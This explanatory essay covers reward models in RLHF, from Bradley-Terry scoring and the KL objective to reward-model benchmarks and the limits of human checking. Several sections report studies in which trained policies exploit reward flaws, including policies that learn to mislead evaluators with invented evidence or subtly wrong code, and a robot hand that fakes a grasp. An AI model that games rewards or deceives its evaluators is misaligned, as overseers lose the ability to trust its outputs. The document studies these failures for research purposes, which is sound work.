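# Why reward models trained on human preferences are hard to oversee, and what uncertainty and multiple objectives can do about it

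## What a reward model is and what it would mean to check one

A reward model is a neural network that gives a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human comparisons. People read two or more responses and say which they prefer, and an optimiser adjusts the network until the preferred responses tend to score higher. Developers then use the scores to train another network, the language model that users will eventually talk to. Researchers call this language model the policy and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

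Most people can say which of two condolence letters is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Training a policy requires scores for far more responses than people could read, so a reward model trained on human preferences supplies them. Its score only approximates what the developers want from a response (the response's target quality), and the approximation has to hold on text that no person has read.

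RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one component of "post-training", the work that developers do on a language model after its initial training on web text. When a program can verify an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers increasingly train on the result of that check. They use reward models built from preferences for the rest, which is largely style and human preferences that are hard to quantify.

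### From comparisons to scores

The standard recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3, and then to rank responses to about 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore kept each prompt's pairs together in one training step. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while members of a separate group, whose judgements were not used in training, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

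The reward model itself was a language model with its last layer removed. That layer normally predicts the next piece of text; in its place the team put one that outputs a single number. To connect such numbers to human choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

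$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over the collected comparisons. When the response that the person chose is ahead by 1, this loss is 0.31; when it is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the optimiser pushes the two scores towards the right order.

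If two responses to a prompt score 3 and 2, adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 1, the predicted preference at 73%, and the loss unchanged. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. So a score has no meaning by itself. The InstructGPT team had to pick a zero point by hand, and shifted all the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Even then, the comparisons did not settle whether a response scoring 4 on a tax question was better than one scoring 2 on a request for a limerick, because no contractor compared responses to different prompts.

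The formula also depends on assumptions about people. Someone might prefer a thorough answer to a brief one, a brief one to a funny one, and the funny one to the thorough one. No three numbers can reproduce that cycle, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limit. Strength of preference can also be lost. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which evaluators always value type A responses at 1. They value type B responses at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook the merit. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them will score A higher.

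### From scores to a policy

With the reward model in place, developers train the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from the model it started as. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

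The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Casper and colleagues note from earlier experiments that, without this KL penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense that scores well. OpenAI included it in InstructGPT to limit overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while target quality falls.

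The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(score/β), then uses $Z$ to rescale the results so that they sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* gives a proof in a few lines.

 The proof, published in 2026, rewrites the objective as

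$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy has no influence on $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi = \pi^*$, which makes the KL term zero. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and to control theory of the 2000s, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

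The optimal policy can depend heavily on $\beta$. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The starting model writes A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of A grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, and the optimal policy writes A 2.7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the policy writes A 99.6% of the time. These results would be the same even if A were no better than B and the extra point were the reward model's mistake. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt also leaves the policy unchanged, because the constant cancels against $Z$. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

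Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible text, so developers approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the score and trained the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward model is then implicit in the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's.

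Developers can also use the scores without training the policy. In best-of-N, the language model draws N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. Best-of-N still favours responses that the reward model overrates, because a rare one needs to turn up only once among the N. If one response in a hundred has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all unflawed responses, the chosen response has the flaw 1% of the time with a single draw, about 10% with best-of-10 and about 63% with best-of-100.

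### Two kinds of doubt about a score

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more or better data could remove. Someone who has just started a new job does not know how long the commute usually takes, but will after a few weeks of travelling. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains however much data one collects. After a year, the same commuter knows the average journey time but still cannot say whether tomorrow's bus will be late.

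Both arise with reward models, and a predicted preference of 50% can come from either. Perhaps people really do split evenly on the pair. Or perhaps the training data contained nothing like it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out the standard way to separate the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big]$$

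Here $Y$ is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ ranges over the reward models that remain plausible given the data. The left-hand term of the sum is the epistemic part and the right-hand term is the aleatoric part. If two equally plausible reward models both predict a 50% chance that the person prefers A, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now epistemic. Collecting more comparisons would help in the second case but not in the first.

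The contractors' agreement rate gives a rough idea of the size of the aleatoric part. If all response pairs were equally hard, which is unrealistic, two people who each independently sided with the majority view 84% of the time would agree about 73% of the time. Even a reward model that matched the majority on every pair would then get about 16% of individual judgements wrong.

Whether to attribute noise to the person's choice or to the score itself is partly a modelling decision. *RewardUQ* explains that the usual Bradley-Terry assumption treats the true score as a fixed number and attributes all the randomness to the person's choice, so any uncertainty about the score is epistemic. Other researchers let the score itself vary. The decision matters when raters disagree consistently and for good reasons, because the usual assumption treats their disagreement as noise around a single score,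 which then follows the majority's preference.

### What a check could consist of

One way to check a reward model is to inspect the function itself and work out which features of a response raise the score. This could reveal a flaw before any policy learned to exploit it. But InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters, with no labels to show what they represented, and Casper and colleagues called explaining AI systems in terms humans can understand an unsolved problem.

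Testing the predictions is far easier. Developers hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the preferred response gets the higher score. But these comparisons usually pair ordinary responses, whereas a reward model is typically least accurate away from its training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy. The count also ignores the size of an error. Overrating a response by ten points counts the same as overrating it by just enough to reverse a pair, even though the larger error increases exp(score/β) by a much larger factor.

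The remaining option is to train a policy on the scores and judge what it writes. Casper and colleagues described this as the typical way to evaluate a reward model, but an indirect one. Researchers generally build a reward model because they do not know the true reward, so they cannot compare the learned function with it. They judge the trained policy instead, which also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy's architecture, the computing budget and other settings. If the policy is bad, they cannot tell from that alone whether the reward model or one of these other factors was at fault.

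Their other point, which is harder to fix through engineering, is that developers use human approval both to train the reward model and to grade the resulting policy, so failures of training and evaluation will tend to coincide. They cite an experiment in which evaluators watched two-dimensional renderings of a simulated robotic hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, and the evaluators could not tell this from a real grasp. The same people would have approved the finished policy if they had graded it from the same renderings.

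Casper and colleagues nevertheless classed the evaluation of reward models as a "tractable" problem, arguing that developers can address it with "thorough and expensive evaluations". Their view seems right about the noise and the cost, but less convincing about the signal that training and evaluation share. More approval ratings repeat whatever the raters overlook, and the same survey lists people's inability to judge difficult tasks, and the ease of misleading them, as fundamental limits of RLHF. Still, training and evaluation need not rely on exactly the same signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The team also tested the policy on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Where a fact can settle the question,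 evaluators don't have to rely on approval, though this covers only a small part of what people want from a response.

Casper and colleagues listed three remedies for the reward model itself. People could give the rewards directly in some safety-critical settings, instead of using a learned model. Evaluators could rate responses on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so that developers could adjust the balance between them. Developers could also represent uncertainty about the learned reward, so that the policy avoids unfamiliar situations or switches to a safe fallback.

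The evidence they cited was thin. They named only one work, from 2017, in support of direct human reward. Their case for multiple objectives relied on the argument that one reward function is too simple to represent human preferences. They supported the use of uncertainty by pointing to policies that avoid unseen states, and to ensembles (several reward models that score the same response). They credited ensembles with making text more varied and helping to choose which comparisons to collect. They reported no measurements showing that any of the three approaches reduced overoptimisation in a language model. They also cited a 2022 paper by Gleave and Irving in favour of using ensembles to choose comparisons, but elsewhere cited the same paper for its warning that the confidence estimates from ensembles can be unreliable.

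## Why people cannot check a reward model by reading its scores

The obvious way to check a reward model is to take a few hundred prompts, compare two responses to each, and look for pairs in which the worse response scores higher. A few hours of this will catch a crude fault, such as high scores for empty responses, but is much less likely to catch the faults that training exploits. Those faults often appear in responses that nobody has read, and anyone who did read them might agree with the scores.

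### How little a reader covers

Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step the policy writes 8 responses to each of 512 prompts. The reward model then scores about 4.1 million responses, and a person who reads 200 of them sees about one in 20,000.

Now suppose the reward model gives an extra point to any response that contains an invented quotation, and the starting model writes such a response once in a thousand times. A person who reads 200 of the starting model's responses has an 82% chance of seeing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to read about 3,000, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. Training then makes these responses common. If all other responses score the same and β is 0.1, the optimal policy includes invented quotations in 96% of its responses.

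By that stage, a reader who can recognise an invented quotation will find the flaw easily. Developers usually deal with the policy's drift by collecting fresh comparisons of its new responses at intervals. Casper and colleagues point out that the interval is hard to choose. If it is too short, developers waste information in the comparisons they already have, and if it is too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They also point out that features the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, while features it underrates disappear. Readers can therefore mark down the overrated features, but they can't correct the scores of underrated ones that they no longer see.

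### What the scores leave open

Reading more would help with rare flaws, but different reward functions can also rank every pair a person reads the same way. Suppose the accurate responses in a sample all sound confident and the inaccurate ones all sound hesitant. A reward model that has learned to score accuracy will rank every pair the same way as one that has learned to score confidence, and a reader will approve of both. The two models would score a confident wrong answer differently, but the sample doesn't contain one.

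Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward would remain even with unlimited comparisons. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step, and a person compares stretches of its behaviour by their total reward. If people err more often when two totals are close, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they choose each stretch. Comparisons of stretches of every length then determine the reward for every step that can occur. If people compare only complete runs, a learner could still move reward from one step to another, adding some for entering a state and subtracting a corresponding amount for leaving it, without changing any comparison. If people never err,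 their choices show only which total is higher, which leaves more ambiguity about the reward than choices with Bradley-Terry errors do.

An example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, shows why the right order may not be enough. A reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for leaving the car parked and −50 for a crash. Anyone who reads those scores beside the outcomes will find nothing wrong. But a car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages

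$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

which beats the parked car, and most people would rather leave it parked. The crash would have to score below −90 to reflect that. Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes cannot distinguish −50 from −100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula they could in principle, but only through how often someone prefers the crash to the parked car, and even at −50 the formula puts that at about once in 5 × 10²¹ choices. Skalse and colleagues themselves stress how heavily their more favourable results depend on unlimited data and on errors of exactly this form.

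The ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are specific enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment they came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, for the reason the car example illustrates. A change of environment also causes trouble, because comparisons do not determine the reward for any step that could not occur in the old environment. A similar problem may arise when developers use a reward model trained on chat responses to train a policy that sends emails and deletes files, though the theorems do not cover that case directly.

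### When the reader disagrees with a score

A reader who finds a pair that looks wrong cannot conclude much from it, because another reader may well disagree. In the early studies that Casper and colleagues collected, annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time.

A reader who sides with the majority on 84% of pairs, the rate that InstructGPT's agreement figures suggest, will object to about 80 of 500 pairs even if the reward model matches the majority on all of them. If the model has real faults in 10 of the pairs, the reader will object to about 87, and only about eight of those objections, roughly one in ten, will point to a fault. Chance alone moves the count by about eight in either direction, so the reader cannot tell from the number of objections whether the model has faults.

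Using several readers per pair would reduce this noise if it is random, but some of it may be consistent disagreement between readers. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found distinct clusters in people's feedback, and a proof that yes-or-no preferences alone cannot identify a mixture of several reward functions. A reader from a minority cluster could object to many scores that correctly match the majority's choices.

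### Readers who make the annotators' mistakes

Adding readers does not help when most people make the same mistake about a pair. In the earlier example, people overlook the merit of type B responses 60% of the time, so the fitted reward model scores type A 0.41 higher, although A is worth 1 and B averages 4. A person who checks that ordering will agree with it 60% of the time. The majority of a group of independent readers will agree with it 65% of the time with three readers, 73% with nine, and 98% with 101. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time. The average value of its responses, by people's own ratings, falls from 2.5 to about 1.05.

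Numerical ratings would reveal this mistake because B has the higher average. But Casper and colleagues warn that people find ratings harder to give than comparisons, calibrate them poorly, disagree more with one another, and are influenced by the order of the examples. B's average of 4 is also too low if it deserves 10 every time.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far training can exploit such weaknesses. In one task, the policy answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The team trained it against two reward models. One had learned from the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The other had learned from evaluators who judged answers and arguments without a time limit. The team then paid 35 people, most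 of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the policy's answers from before and after RLHF. These people had three minutes per item and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one.

The other task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

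In all three set-ups correctness barely rose, while approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
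| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance. That model had learned from unhurried judgements, so more careful annotation did not protect the people who checked the result. They were making an effort, too. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The policy had learned to cherry-pick or invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some incorrect ones passed every test that the students wrote. Policies trained on actual correctness instead became more correct and misled people far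 less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The checkers had only three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, and few people can read more than 1,000 words in that time. With an hour they would surely do better, but they might still not do well. Casper and colleagues cite a study of model-written summaries in which evaluators had unlimited time and still missed more than half of the critical errors. The policies were small, with seven billion parameters, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about larger ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that spot-checks by developers can fail for the same reason, and include themselves among the people who could miss the problem.

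### What people make of a reward they can see in full

People might do better if they could inspect the reward function itself. The studies that come closest to testing this used hand-written rewards with a few visible terms rather than networks trained on comparisons.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid.

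One participant assigned rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. Each number looks defensible by itself, but the agent maximises the sum over time, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step without eating. Of the 30 participants, 83% ranked the states one at a time in this way, and only 30% remarked on how the rewards would add up. This particular mistake cannot occur when a reward model gives a single score to a finished response. But checking scores one by one still encourages people to ask whether each number looks right, and not what a policy would do to obtain it.

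The 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues used the same grid world and an easier task. Eleven practitioners watched videos of 12 runs, ranked from best to worst, and then had to say which of two reward functions better matched the ranking. Reading the functions alone, they chose the one that produced better policies 65% of the time, and 55% of the participants did no better than chance. When they also saw an alignment score for each function, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The score is based on a count. Take every pair of runs that the expert ranked, count the pairs that the reward function puts in the same order and those that it reverses, and, if there are no ties, compute

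$$\frac{\text{same order} - \text{reversed}}{\text{same order} + \text{reversed}}$$

This score runs from −1 to 1. In the car example, a person would rank the risky car below the parked one. The reward function reverses that pair but orders the other five correctly, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The control group worked much like someone reading a reward model's scores. For each pair of video clips, participants saw which one the expert preferred and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. They could revise the weights as often as they liked. Policies trained on the control group's reward functions landed on the target in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the group that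 also saw the alignment score. These averages are unreliable because the control group had only five people and the other group six. The control group's mean and standard error were both 0.20, so one participant's reward function must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. Participants revised their weights 44 times on average with the alignment score and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand was too laborious, and went on to train reward models on the preferences instead.

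In both studies, a count over many pairs helped people, and accuracy benchmarks for reward models use the same idea. The count is only as reliable as the ranking it is based on. In the 2025 study, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, which someone checking a language model's reward does not have.

An explanation does not guarantee understanding either. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested explanations of an agent in a strategy game on 124 people. Some saw where the agent was directing its attention, some saw a breakdown of the rewards it expected, and some saw both. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed four ways to test such understanding. People could describe how the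 agent decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several behaviours, or demonstrate the behaviour they think would earn the most reward. Choosing between behaviours is easy to adapt to text. A checker could read two responses and guess which one scores higher before looking at the scores, since seeing the scores first would make it impossible to tell whether the checker could have predicted them.

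### Having people give the rewards

If people cannot check the reward model, developers could drop it and have people score the policy's responses during training. This idea is older than RLHF for language models. In TAMER, a method Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action it predicts will get the most approval. TAMER still relies on a learned model of human feedback, though the person can keep correcting it. COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, uses the signals to adjust the policy directly. It is based on the observation that people judge an action relative to what the agent usually does, so they praise an improvement at first but stop once it becomes routine.

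In the training run described above, using human judgements directly as the reward would take 4.1 million of them. At a minute each, that is about 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work. Split among 1,000 people, it would be 68 hours each. At $15 an hour, the work would cost about $1 million, which a large company could pay, but for most developers human judgement is, as Wen and colleagues put it, "too expensive to directly optimize". This estimate is optimistic because it covers only one run, with one opinion per response, and developers usually need several runs to find good settings. It also assumes that a minute is enough. Wen and colleagues gave their students ten minutes, which would raise the total to about 680,000 hours, and those students misjudged 31% of programs even before RLHF.

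Having people reward the policy directly removes two of the difficulties, because a person reads every response the policy learns from and no network has to guess what that person would have said. But the noise and the shared mistakes remain, and the mistakes may become easier to exploit. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the policy never received a reward from the people who later judged it, so it had to mislead them with tricks it had learned from a substitute. A policy rewarded by people directly would get immediate feedback on what fools them. In tasks with many steps, people's short-sightedness adds to the problem. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier finding that non-experts who give feedback also judge each step in isolation.

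People can still give rewards directly when few judgements are needed and they can see whether the task has succeeded. A robot that tries to stack boxes 500 times a day needs only 500 judgements a day, and people can easily see whether a stack has fallen. For a language model, a short final training stage of 20 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 4 responses per prompt, needs 5,120 judgements, or about 85 hours of work at a minute each. Developers could have specialists spend those hours judging responses to medical or legal prompts, and use the reward model to score the rest.

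## Testing a reward model on comparisons and by optimising against it

Counting a reward model's correct choices on held-out comparisons takes much less work than optimising against it and judging the result. However, the count only partly predicts how a training run will turn out.

### Benchmarks of held-out comparisons

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Many pairs have a fairly clear right choice, such as working code over code with a bug. Random guessing scores 50%. By early 2025, a reward model with only three billion parameters scored 90.9%, which left little room to tell good models apart.

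*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Its 1,865 prompts generally come with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, because reusing prompts from other benchmarks can exaggerate how well a reward model predicts results on those benchmarks. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A sixth group, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones.

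The labels are more trustworthy in some domains than in others. A program can check whether an answer avoids the letter u. But for factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues asked two language models to judge each response separately and kept it only if they agreed, with spot checks by hand. If both models wrongly judged a false response to be accurate, it could therefore be labelled correct.

The best reward model in their 2025 results averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but 66.3% on following precise instructions, where only two of the 21 leading models they list passed 60%. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report higher figures for newer language models acting as judges, including 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 93.4% for GPT-5. But they turned the benchmark into pairs, which is easier than picking the right response out of four. A judge that prefers the right response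 to each wrong one 92% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the right one out of four only 78% of the time. By this rough conversion, the newer judges are no better than the 2025 leader.

### How well the benchmarks predict results

The benchmark predicts best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

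Benchmark scores are poor predictors of how well a reward model will train a policy. The same team used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These had started from a different language model than the policy had, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy's starting model, rather than download the top reward model itself.

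Other experiments support the same conclusion. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with two judges whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed. The judge used in the run that collapsed had more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. A comparison of two judges is too small to establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, but it shows that policies trained with almost equally accurate judges can end up with opposite results.

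*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a larger comparison in creative writing. Its judges were language models that read two stories and picked the better one, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy, according to a 32-billion-parameter judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the worse results, and a check with another judge was inconclusive.

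### Why accuracy can mislead

A test can miss a rare flaw, which training may then make common. Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except for one worthless response in a million, which it puts two points above all the others. A test of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of including one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and produces it 99.8% of the time. The test error is almost zero, but the regret, which is the difference in target quality between the best available policy and the trained one, is about as large as it can be.

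Real training stops well short of that optimum, which offers some protection. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In these methods, a response affects an update in proportion to its current probability, so a reward error on a response the policy almost never writes has almost no effect at first. They prove this for a simplified policy with a single prompt. The proof covers only errors on responses below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues, so a flaw that has no effect in a short run could ruin a longer one.

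Shang and colleagues also show that some reward model errors help training. If the policy often writes a mediocre answer and seldom an excellent one, a correct reward model gives the mediocre answer an above-average score. Training then makes that answer more common, and the policy can keep giving it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score helps the policy avoid this. They devised versions of accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted a policy's performance after training better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was still sometimes weak.

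Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 put three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but if the responses are equally likely, the variance of the first set is 2,500 times smaller. A policy gradient update depends on how far each score is from the average, so the closely spaced scores barely change the policy. Multiplying them all by 50 would fix this case, but rescaling would not help with a reward model that uses most of its range to separate gibberish from prose and scores all competent answers almost alike.

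Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower bound on training time that grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises tenfold, even for a perfectly accurate reward model. The variance is taken over responses that the policy is likely to write, so a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

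In their experiments, a high-quality reward model stood in for people. They trained five reward models on its judgements, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order:

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
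|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not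 hold in general.

Razin and colleagues say explicitly that accuracy still matters. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models, and could fall. One publicly available reward model had the highest variance of those they tested. Optimising against it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise to match. A reward model's variance affects how fast the policy changes, but whether those changes are useful depends on its accuracy. For best-of-N, which depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

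The table also shows that the choice of test responses matters. A developer with only the dataset's comparisons would pick the model trained on that dataset, which got 76.2% of them right. That model was right on 58.7% of comparisons between the policy's own responses, the only ones it would have to score in training. Collecting a few hundred of these comparisons before training would have revealed the lower accuracy.

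### Agreement across prompts and within them

Some developers check a reward model or a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. This can go wrong in a way that a small invented example makes plain. Response A is better than response B for each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Quality of A | Quality of B | Score of A | Score of B | Best-of-2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
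| Name the capital of France | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | B |
| Summarise a long article | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Prove a difficult theorem | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | B |

Across all six responses, the correlation between score and quality is 0.92, yet best-of-2 keeps the worse response every time. The kept responses have an average quality of 5, compared with 5.5 for choosing at random. The reward model has learned which prompts tend to get good answers, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. It doesn't help training either, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

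A milder version of this occurs in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The overall correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance, and its choices captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

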